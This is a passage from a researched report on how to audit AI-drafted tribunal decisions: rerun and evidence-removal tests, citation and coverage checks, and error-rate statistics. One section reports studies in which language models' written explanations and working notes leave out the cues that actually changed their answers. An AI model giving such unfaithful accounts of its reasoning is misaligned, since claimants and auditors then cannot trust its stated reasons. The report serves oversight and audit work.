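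A model can also change under the same name. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 7 of 11 questions about rules with nested exceptions. In a later test with the same prompt format, it answered all 74 questions in the full set correctly. Eleven questions is very few, and the paper promotes a rule-based alternative to language models. Still, if a model has improved since it wrongly denied a claim, rerunning the case can produce the correct decision and hide the error.

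Even a frozen model can give different answers to identical input. The model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, but answers can still differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. When two words are almost equally likely, that slight change can alter which one the model picks, and then all the text that follows. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests as one batch, and that the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab called this varying load the main cause of the differences.

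Engineers can remove this variation with some loss of speed, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A tribunal that runs its own model could do so for audits. The system would then give the same answer every time to the same version of the file, but in a close case, changing a few words might still reverse the answer. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become more consistent across repeats while becoming less consistent across wordings.

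#### How often legal answers change

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) chose 500 US appeals on which the judges had split and condensed each to five paragraphs. They asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature 0, which side should win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; they differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

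Those models are now old, and one different answer in 20 was enough to count as unstable. Newer models seem steadier, though the studies measure this in different ways. When Suttle and Lillis gave models the facts of 15 split appeals without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92%. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost identical marks when it re-marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers, while the marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied a little.

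Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 questions about contracts, twelve times each. The model answered 25 of them the same way every time, and four of those answers were wrong.

Most of the variation is in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each. Its ten verdicts agreed on 80% of the pairs, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to immigration cases decided by a clear rule, such as a filing deadline. Outcomes shifted by 0.8 percentage points on average, and for six of the eight models they didn't shift at all. Decisions in benefit appeals about a deadline should therefore be more stable than those in appeals about whether someone had good cause to miss work.

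If 20 runs on the full file produce 11 grants and 9 denials, chance decided the case, and the auditor can report that before she removes any evidence. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from office for settling a custody question with a coin toss.

### Removing one item

In a removal test, the auditor reruns the case several times with one item of evidence removed. Suppose another worker missed a shift and won her appeal. Her file includes an email from her employer confirming that she reported the absence, and a hospital letter with the dates of her treatment. The auditor runs the full file 20 times, then 20 times without the email and 20 times without the letter.

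| File | Grants in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| Full file | 18 |
| Without the employer's email | 5 |
| Without the hospital letter | 17 |

If the email had no effect, the 23 grants in the first two rows would have fallen between the two sets at random, like 23 red cards in a deck of 40 dealt into two piles of 20. Fisher's exact test shows that a split at least as uneven as 18 and 5 would come up about once in 15,000 deals. So the email almost certainly affected the decision.

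The reruns show no such effect for the hospital letter. The full file and the file without the letter produced 35 grants between them, split 18 and 17. But 20 reruns of each file are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points in the grant rate to a rise of 17.

With 18 grants from the full file, the count after a removal has to drop to 11 or lower for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. An auditor who tests 40 items in a case at that threshold could expect up to two false alarms. If she divides the threshold by 40 to allow for this, the count has to drop to 7 or lower, and the result for the email still meets this stricter threshold.

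The auditor must also remove every trace of the item, including its entry in the exhibit list and any summary of it. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) reports removal tests on AI systems that investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. In 42 of 62 cases, the researchers' check found that other documents might restate the removed evidence.

If a search selects 12 items for the model and the auditor deletes one of them from the file, the thirteenth takes its place. That test shows what would have happened if the claimant had never sent the item. To learn what the item itself contributed, the auditor should delete it from the prompt and leave the other 11 in place.

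Removing evidence also shortens the file, which might itself change the result. Bi and colleagues therefore made control files by removing the same number of items but keeping the evidence that supported the conclusion. In 23 cases where the evidence was good enough to establish a cause, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached a conclusion 100% of the time on the control files and 93% of the time without the supporting evidence. GPT-6 Sol's rate fell from 83% to 35%. The comparison is biased in favor of GPT-6 Sol, because the researchers defined the supporting evidence as whatever that model cited. Gemini may also have found enough support in what remained. Even so, 93% is worryingly high for files missing the main grounds for a conclusion.

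Models can also rely on what they learned in training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) gives this as a reason fact-checking models often keep their verdict after the evidence for it is removed. This should matter less in a benefit appeal, since a model is unlikely to have learned about one worker's hospital stay, but it could matter if the dispute involves a well-known employer or a public event.

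### When two letters contain the same facts

The worker's file also contains a letter from her own doctor with the same treatment dates. The auditor tests the two letters together.

| Medical letters in the file | Grants in 20 reruns | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 90% |
| Hospital letter only | 18 | 90% |
| Doctor's letter only | 17 | 85% |
| Neither | 4 | 20% |

The worker usually loses without the medical evidence, but the auditor would have concluded that it made no difference if she had removed only one of the letters at a time.

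The Shapley value is a way to divide the credit fairly. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players. Imagine adding the items to the file one by one in a random order and noting how much each raises the grant rate when it arrives. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

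The item is i, the number of items under test is n, and S is a group of the other items under test. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The number of items in S is |S|, and v(S) is the grant rate when the file contains S and everything that isn't under test. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket gives the share of orders in which exactly the items in S come before i.

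With two letters, each arrives first in half the orders:

Hospital letter: ½ × (90 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 85) = 37.5 points

Doctor's letter: ½ × (85 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 32.5 points

The two values add up to 70 points, the difference between having both letters and having neither. The gap between the two values comes from a single grant, so it is not meaningful.

The exact calculation for all 40 items in a file would require testing about 1.1 trillion combinations. An auditor could estimate the result from a sample of random orders of the items, but many of the combinations would be files that no tribunal would decide, such as one containing only a parking receipt. For most audits, finding the overlapping items and removing them together is enough.

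### What an unchanged result can't prove

If removing an item doesn't change the result, the auditor still can't conclude that the model ignored it. The model may have read the item and rightly given it no weight, as a referee would with a character reference in a dispute about a filing deadline. Or another document may have contained the same facts.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the name of a precedent in extracts from US judgments with "Doe v. Roe" and asked models to choose the correct legal holding. The answer changed 0% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. As they acknowledge, the rest of the extract may have contained all that the models needed, so when an answer didn't change, the test can't show whether the model ignored the name or the name was redundant.

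A changed result also does not prove that the model used the item well, since the model may have misread it. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) reports some influenza cases in which the model ranked influenza higher after the researchers removed a set of findings, which suggests that those findings had pushed the model towards another diagnosis.

Alteration tests partly solve the problem of the unchanged result. The auditor changes an item of evidence so that a system that read it should decide differently. In the worker's case, the auditor moves the treatment dates in both letters to the following week, so they no longer cover the missed shift. If the grants fall from 18 to about 4, the model was using the dates. If they stay at 18, the tribunal should explain why the result didn't change even though the letters no longer excuse the absence.

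She also needs to know how often a harmless change alters the result. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two versions of a complaint that differed only in writing style led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 mini. Sadhu and colleagues found much more variation in five open models on 30 human rights cases. Swapping the article of the European Convention that the question asked about changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, but rewording the question changed 14% to 23%. An auditor who skipped the rewording would have overestimated the article's influence. For the worker's letters, she could change the hospital's phone number and run the file another 20 times.

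Alteration tests also work on a large scale. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases in which one decisive fact differs, so that the charge holds in one version and fails in the other. They also took cases from other collections and removed the decisive evidence, or left only the accusation. In one of these sets, Qwen3-8B still found the charge established in 63% of the cases with too little evidence, and GLM-4-9B did so in 84%. A tribunal would probably use a better model than these small ones, but an accuracy test made up only of well-supported charges would miss this kind of error.

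In the same study, models trained on the matched pairs were almost perfect on new pairs of the same kind, yet they accepted 94% to 97% of the unsupported charges in the other collections. They may have learned to recognise how the researchers had rewritten the cases instead of learning to check the evidence. Rather than rely on published tests, an auditor should therefore write her own alterations and keep them from the vendor.

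The hardest part is making the altered file believable. The new treatment dates may conflict with a pharmacy receipt or the worker's testimony, and a model that distrusts the altered letters could be reasoning well. The auditor can alter the receipt and the testimony to match, but then she can't be sure which change affected the decision. *MM-SCALE* (2026) replaced images with grey squares and text with placeholders. Because such inputs can look unlike normal ones, the paper treats a changed verdict as evidence that the model is sensitive to the input, not as proof of how it reasons internally. Someone who hasn't seen the results should check that the altered file makes sense, and nobody should store it where it could get into a live case.

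### Changing the order, and the problem of long files

An order test keeps every item of evidence and changes only their order. The decision should stay the same, since a document doesn't become stronger evidence by being first in the file.

When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. They compared this with how often each model gave its usual answer when it had no arguments to read, and concluded that order had a substantial effect for almost all the models. This comparison may overstate the effect. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is nearly twice the rate of unusual answers, 1 − p, when p is high. The third column below applies this formula to each model's average p to give the most disagreement that chance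 alone should produce.

| Model | Usual answer, no arguments | Most disagreement expected between identical runs | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 15% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 88% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 40% | 58% |

Order probably affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, but these figures show no sign of an effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better control is to repeat the full prompt, arguments included, in the original order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) did this with four small open models that compared pairs of answers. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them.

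An item's position may matter more in a long file. Language models from a few years ago often used material at the start and end of a long input better than material in the middle. Today's models accept much longer inputs, but there is little recent evidence on how well they use everything in a file as long as a tribunal's. In Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a test on Canadian court cases, the best model scored 79% in May 2026. Models often found only some of the relevant passages and relied on general knowledge for the rest, despite instructions not to.

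Bi and colleagues compared two ways of reading their 20 largest files. When a small model they had trained for the task requested documents itself, it reached a conclusion in 93% of the cases that warranted one, compared with 61% when it received the whole file at once. But it identified the main cause more often with the whole file, so neither method was clearly better.

An auditor can test the tribunal's own system by putting one decisive item at the start, in the middle and at the end of a full-length file, with 20 reruns for each position. If the system opens documents one at a time, she should first check which ones it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) works this out from the record of each run, down to the lines the software read.

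### Cheaper estimates and choosing what to test

A full set of removal tests is expensive. With 40 removals and a baseline at 20 reruns each, over 100 audited cases:

(40 + 1) × 20 × 100 = 82,000 runs

At an assumed 10 cents a run, the 82,000 runs would cost $8,200, which a large agency could easily afford. At a dollar a run, they would cost $82,000. Nevada reports that a draft takes two minutes. At that speed, the runs would take 114 days if done one after another, though a tribunal could do many at once.

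Context attribution methods estimate the influence of each part of the input with far fewer runs. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random groups of passages and records how the probability of the model's original response changes. It then fits an equation that gives each passage a weight, most of them zero. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Some of the random groups contain both copies of a duplicated fact, so the method can detect an influence that removing one passage at a time would miss.

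It also saves time because, for each removal, the model only calculates how likely the original draft would have been without the missing passages, instead of writing a new draft. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which vendors don't always provide. The weights also show what influenced the wording of one draft, which may differ from what decided the outcome, so the auditor should confirm the largest ones with ordinary reruns.

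*AttriBoT* (2024) saves more computation by testing passages in groups and by using a smaller model in place of the tribunal's own. The smaller model's results match the tribunal model's less closely, so an auditor should use it only to choose which items to test on the tribunal's own model.

She can also group items in ordinary removal tests. Suppose she divides the 40 items into five groups of eight, such as medical records and correspondence with the employer. Testing the groups and a baseline takes 6 × 20 × 100 = 12,000 runs. If one group matters in each case, testing its eight items separately takes another 16,000, for a total of 28,000. This also catches duplicates if they are in the same group. It can miss two items in one group that push the decision in opposite directions.

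If retrieval passes only 12 of the 40 items to the model, the auditor should add the other 28 to the prompt together in one extra test and check whether the result changes. Removing them individually would test nothing, since they were never in the prompt. Twelve removals, one addition and a baseline come to 28,000 runs over 100 cases.

Auditors can also reduce the number of reruns by starting with five per test and going on to 20 only where the results are mixed. Clear cases rarely need more than five. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one system changed its verdict only on items it had rated close to even. But five reruns can miss a real effect. If removing an item of evidence cuts the grant rate from 100% to 80%, all five reruns will still be grants about a third of the time.

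If the budget is still too small, the auditor should start with the evidence that the losing party relied on most, especially anything that contradicts the tribunal's findings. She should also test a few random items from each file, because if she tests only what ought to matter, she won't discover that the decision depended on something irrelevant, such as the address on an envelope.

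## Checking the written reasons against the case file

Removal and alteration tests require access to the software, but anyone with the case file can check the written reasons. The auditor checks, in order, whether each cited document or authority exists, whether it supports the claim it is cited for, whether the decision addresses each disputed issue, and whether the decision deals with the strongest evidence against its conclusion. A program can do much of the citation checking for every decision. The last two checks need someone who has read the file, so the auditor does them on a random sample.

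### Checking the citations

The auditor lists every case, statute, exhibit and witness the decision refers to. She looks up each case and statute in an official legal database, and each exhibit and witness in the evidence inventory. Both the name and the number have to match, because a false citation can have the number of a real case, as several did in the Quebec arbitration award.

Drafting software can invent evidence as well as case law. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used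 the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which his court had docketed by mistake.

The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days, and the court replaced the order. But the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist, as the news site Mississippi Today pointed out that month. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction that followed and gave the case to another judge. After any correction, an auditor should check the whole decision again, not just the passages people complained about, and she also needs the original. Wingate's court had removed its original order from public view, and the appeals judges could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

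Once the auditor knows that a source exists, she opens it and reads the relevant passage. A program can check quotations. In the Mississippi order, a text search would have shown in seconds that four phrases attributed to the statute appear nowhere in it. A person has to check paraphrases. If a doctor's letter says that a worker "attended the clinic on Tuesday" and the decision says that the worker was in hospital all day, the letter supports only part of the claim. If the source is a legal authority, the auditor also checks that it is still good law and applies to this kind of case.

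### The Georgia orders

In many American state courts, a lawyer for one side drafts an order and the judge signs it. The judge is then in much the same position as a referee who signs a draft written by software, except that the lawyer wants one side to win. Two Georgia cases from 2026 show how badly the judge's review of the draft can fail.

The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) concerns a woman serving a life sentence for murder who asked for a new trial. The trial court refused in September 2025, in an order largely prepared by the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie. The justices found nine citations in the order to cases that don't exist or don't support the point. When they raised this at oral argument in March 2026, Leslie said she didn't believe the citations had been in her version and that somebody had revised the order. The justices pointed out that the same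 cases appeared in her briefs.

A week after the court ordered her to explain in writing, Leslie admitted that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order without verifying the citations. She identified 12 more bad citations in her trial-court briefing. One of the 12 was also in the signed order, and the justices then found another that was in both the briefing and the order. So the order contained at least 11 bad citations, two of which the justices had missed in their first list. An auditor who finds a few false citations should therefore check all the others.

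The court cancelled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, three former school employees sued for race discrimination. The trial judge refused to dismiss their claims, in an order drafted by their lawyer. The school district appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals decided the case in June. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the list of faults the appeal court found in the order. It cited federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases, and relied on at least one case that doesn't exist. The appeal court reversed parts of the ruling and sent the federal discrimination claims back for reconsideration,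 according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*.

Looking up every citation in the Henry County order would have exposed the invented case, and reading the sources would have exposed the misquotations. But checking citations can't reveal a binding precedent that the order never cited, so the auditor also has to know which precedents the order should have cited.

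Neither case shows how often judges sign such orders, because both came to light only on appeal. The same Georgia appeal court had already caught a trial judge citing apparently invented cases in a 2025 divorce, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025).

Some Georgia judges have responded with new rules for lawyers. Emadi's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) covers proposed orders as well as briefs in one Fulton County judge's cases. Judges in Cherokee County now require lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). These rules may make lawyers more careful, but a certificate is only the drafter's word, so someone else still has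 to check the sources.

### A coverage table

The auditor builds a coverage table to find what a decision leaves out. The table lists each disputed issue and item of evidence beside the passage that deals with it. She takes the issues from the appeal form, the employer's response and the hearing recording, because a list taken from the decision would miss any issue the decision ignores. She fills in the evidence before she reads the decision, so that its account of the case doesn't influence her view of what matters.

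Suppose the hypothetical tribunal hears the warehouse worker's appeal, and this time the model receives her full hospital note. The employer claims that she never reported her absence and was fit to work. She says that she phoned her supervisor that morning, that she was still ill, and that the employer doesn't enforce its rule on reporting absences anyway. The tribunal rules against her.

| Disputed issue | Evidence | Whom it helps | Where the decision deals with it |
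|---|---|---|---|
| Did she report the absence? | Supervisor's testimony: "Nobody called me" | Employer | Paragraph 3, quoted correctly |
| Did she report the absence? | Her testimony that she phoned him | Worker | Paragraph 3, rejected as "unsupported" |
| Did she report the absence? | Phone bill with a four-minute call to the supervisor at 10:02 a.m. | Worker | Nowhere |
| Was she fit to work? | Hospital note: discharged at 9 a.m., five hours before her shift | Employer | Paragraph 4, stated correctly |
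| Was she fit to work? | Same note: "rest for 24 hours" | Worker | Nowhere |
| Did the employer enforce its rule? | Co-worker's statement that he missed a shift without calling and got no warning | Worker | Nowhere |

The decision cites the testimony of both witnesses and the hospital note. All three are real, and the decision reports each accurately, so it passes every citation check. But it omits a phone bill that supports her account of the call, half of what the hospital note says about her fitness, and one of the disputed issues.

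A decision may wrongly call a claim "unsupported", and a citation checker would skip the error because there is no source to open. The auditor should therefore search each decision for phrases such as "no evidence" and "did not provide", and check each one against the evidence inventory.

As in *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, whether a gap in the table is an error depends on how important the evidence is. The co-worker's statement might be irrelevant under the state's law. Omitting the phone bill is much harder to excuse, because the bill contradicts the supervisor on an issue that helped decide the case. The tribunal could still have rejected the bill, since a four-minute call might have been a voicemail about something else, but it needed to explain why. Merely listing the bill among the documents considered wouldn't fill the gap.

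The auditor then checks the logged prompts to see whether the bill reached the model. If it did, an alteration test can show whether the bill affected the result.

### Can software find the omissions?

Reading a 40-item file takes time, so a tribunal may want a second program to review its drafts. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), by researchers at Seoul National University and the telecoms company KT, suggests that such a program would be much better at spotting invented content than omissions.

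The test contains 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court decisions. A model reads a judgment, a hypothetical complaint or a statement of facts, then decides whether a statement about it is correct. The false statements contain deliberate errors. Three lawyers reviewed every item and label. The researchers tested 13 models, most of them small, on four tasks. When an item came in several versions or a model answered it several times, the item counted as correct only if every answer was right.

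| Task | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4, the best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising judgments | 74% | 88% |
| Analysing evidence | 71% | 85% |
| Identifying legal issues | 68% | 84% |
| Selecting relevant precedents | 57% | 78% |

The items cover eight types of error: invention, omission, misapplied statutes, demographic bias, giving way to a leading question, sensitivity to wording, inconsistency between repeats, and overstepping into the judge's role. The models averaged 75% accuracy on items about invention but 55% on items about omission, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 93% on invention and about 58% on omission. The models did worst on omission in the selection of precedents, averaging 33%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%.

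In one item, the summary correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void because the borrower lacked the capacity to make decisions, but it left out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted the summary, and a referee who read nothing else would have had no reason to doubt it.

The scores on omissions may be unfairly low. A sample prompt asks whether a summary is accurate, and a summary can be accurate but incomplete. The models also had to answer yes or no, with no room to work through the text, and newer models may do better. The evidence score comes from only 39 source items, in which the models judged what each exhibit listed in a complaint was supposed to prove. They didn't examine the exhibits themselves, so GPT-5.4's score of 85% doesn't measure how well it reads evidence.

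A tribunal would probably get better results by having the program fill in a coverage table than by asking it whether the whole draft is correct. For each item in the case file, the program finds the passage in the draft that deals with it or reports that there isn't one. A person can then decide whether any omission matters.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used software to check disability decisions for years. Staff in its appeals office developed a tool called Insight, which flags possible errors in the decisions of its administrative law judges, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2019). Analysts use it when they recommend whether to uphold a decision, and judges and their decision writers use it on drafts. According to ACT-IAC's *Insight*, the tool analyzes the text of a decision along with other case data and alerts the user before the case moves on.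 It looks for about 30 kinds of problem, mainly breaches of policy and internal contradictions, such as a finding that a claimant can't lift more than ten pounds followed by a conclusion that he can go back to loading trucks.

There is little public evidence that Insight improves decisions. The agency made it compulsory for writers of fully favourable decisions, but a seven-year-old audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that, apart from two internal studies and some usage statistics, nobody was regularly tracking whether the tool met its goals. Some users also complained that its flags were inaccurate. The tool may have improved since then, but even a perfect consistency checker would pass the warehouse worker's decision, because the decision doesn't contradict itself.

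### Why good reasons don't show what caused the result

A decision can cover every issue and item of evidence and still have been driven by something it doesn't mention. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that, at the hearing of the Mississippi appeal, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the lower court. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts that the lower court had maintained that the errors were "clerical" and did not affect its core reasoning. The text of the order couldn't show whether the citations had swayed the court, and nobody can make a judge decide the case again with no memory of them.

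In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and asked two models to explain their answers. The cue was either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer. Only one mentioned the cue, and the rest gave other reasons that were often plausible.

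The models in that study are now very old, but later models that write long working notes before they answer have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its notes mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Notes that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation shouldn't reassure an auditor.

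The research organisation METR found a more encouraging result later in 2025. When the clues were so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the notes almost always showed that the models had used them. This gives some reassurance that notes will show when a model has used evidence that takes several steps to apply, such as the dates that determine whether an appeal was in time. Notes are less likely to reveal the influence of a simple cue, such as a cover sheet that recommends denial, because a model can follow it without mentioning it.

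In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model's working notes reveal such influences much better than its actions and final output alone. A tribunal's published reasons are final output, so the audit log should keep the notes wherever the vendor supplies them. All these models have since been replaced, so the exact percentages measured on them may not apply to a tribunal's current software.

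An auditor can run the same experiment on that software, starting with the worker's full file, which produced 18 grants in 20 reruns. The auditor adds a cover sheet marked "agency recommends denial" and runs the file another 20 times. If the grants fall to 6 and none of the 14 denials mentions the cover sheet, the written reasons omit what probably decided most of those denials.

### Do the causes matter if the reasons are good?

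Lawyers have a good reply to these experiments. A judge writes reasons to show that the law and the evidence justify the result, not to describe what went on in her head. The losing party can then understand the result, and a higher court can correct it. Joseph Hutcheson, a US federal judge, wrote in 1929 that judges decide by hunch and work out the reasoning afterwards for the opinion. If we accept this from judges, it is hard to see why we should hold software to a higher standard.

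The reply is mostly right about questions of law. A higher court can test a legal argument without knowing who or what produced it. In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Opperman relied on genuine authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge.

It is much weaker for evidence, because a court that hears an appeal on the law usually starts from the facts as the decision presents them. The warehouse worker's denial looks well justified until someone compares it with the phone bill, which may never happen if she has no lawyer.

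In a close case, software can also write good reasons for either side, as the models did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study. Such reasons may justify a denial, but the claimant can't learn from them whether her evidence could have changed the decision.

The written reasons in one case also cannot reveal a cause that affects thousands of cases. If the software denies more claims when the employer's form is the first document in the file, each denial can still cite real evidence, address every issue and be upheld on appeal. The auditor would find the pattern only by rerunning files with the documents in a different order.

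## What zero recorded errors can show

The auditor must also decide whether to believe the tribunal's accuracy record. In the hypothetical tribunal, staff reviewed 500 of the year's 10,000 decisions and found no errors. An excellent system could produce that record, but so could a mediocre system with some luck, or a review that wouldn't have noticed an error. A short calculation shows how much luck could explain, but the error count alone can't distinguish an excellent system from a useless review.

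### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of all decisions is wrong, the reviewers pick cases at random, and they recognise every error they see. Each reviewed decision has a 1 − p chance of being correct, so the chance that all n of them are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit for p is the error rate at which a clean review would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

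p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, and the result is called a 95% upper confidence bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the advice in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend the rule for samples larger than 30. With ten cases, it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

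For the tribunal, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%, or 60 wrong decisions a year. The reviewers checked a twentieth of the year's decisions, but accounting for that lowers the limit only to 58. An auditor who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit from 60 to 92. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula because 95% confidence is only a convention.

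The rule also works for subgroups. Drug-safety specialists apply it separately to age groups and sexes, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 50 of the 500 reviewed cases included a phone photograph, the bound for those cases is 6%. Even if the tribunal mishandled 5% of photograph cases, there would be about an 8% chance that the review found no errors in those 50.

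The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, but people often mistake it for an estimate. Suppose one tribunal finds no errors in 100 decisions, and another finds five in 500. The first has an upper bound of 3% and the second an estimated error rate of 1%, but that doesn't make the first three times worse. Its figure is higher because it checked fewer decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such comparisons, and also about combining bounds, because the result becomes too pessimistic. If 500 clean checks of the scanning step and 500 of the drafting step each give a bound of 0.6%, adding them gives 1.2%, but the correct bound for the sum of the two error rates is still 0.6%.

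All of this assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. If they notice only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 1.2%, or 120 wrong decisions a year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered. The auditor should likewise measure what share of errors the reviewers catch before she relies on any bound.

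### How many checks support a claim of one error in 10,000?

To support a claim that the system errs at most once in 10,000 decisions, the reviewers need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 checks without an error. That is every decision the tribunal issues in three years. If they find a single error, they need about 47,000 checks.

A system that only just meets the claim would probably fail this test. If its true error rate were exactly one in 10,000, it would make three errors on average in 30,000 decisions, and reviewers would find none only 5% of the time. A system that erred once in 100,000 decisions would have a 74% chance of a clean result.

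The tribunal needs fewer checks if it claims only that at most one of last year's 10,000 decisions was wrong. The reviewers can then stop at about 7,800, because if two decisions were wrong, a random sample of that size would miss both less than 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries: reports of none from 99% of a city's residents are much better evidence than reports of none from 10%, provided the residents are telling the truth. But a finding about last year's decisions is weaker evidence about next year's. For either last year or the system in general, 500 reviews are far too few to support a claim of one error in 10,000.

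### When agreement becomes suspicious

More clean reviews lower the upper bound on the error rate. However, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* that more clean reviews can reduce an auditor's confidence if a hidden failure would produce the same clean results.

Gunn and colleagues give the example of a police line-up with six people. In an experiment with a simulated crime, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% still picked somebody, so Gunn and colleagues assumed that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect one-sixth as often, or 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the other five people look nothing like the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. They also assumed that the suspect is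 as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone looks at the line-up.

The table applies their model to witnesses who all pick the suspect.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

The first three witnesses who pick the suspect make guilt more likely, but each additional one after that makes it less likely. At a fair line-up, ten witnesses would all pick a guilty man only about once in 700 times, because each has a 48% chance of failing to pick him. At a biased line-up, all ten would pick the suspect 35% of the time. Biased line-ups are rare, but it is even rarer for all ten witnesses to pick the suspect at a fair one, so the line-up was probably biased and the witnesses' choices are weak evidence of guilt. If one of the ten picks somebody else, the probability of guilt rises from 59%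 to 82%.

### The tribunal's 500 clean reviews

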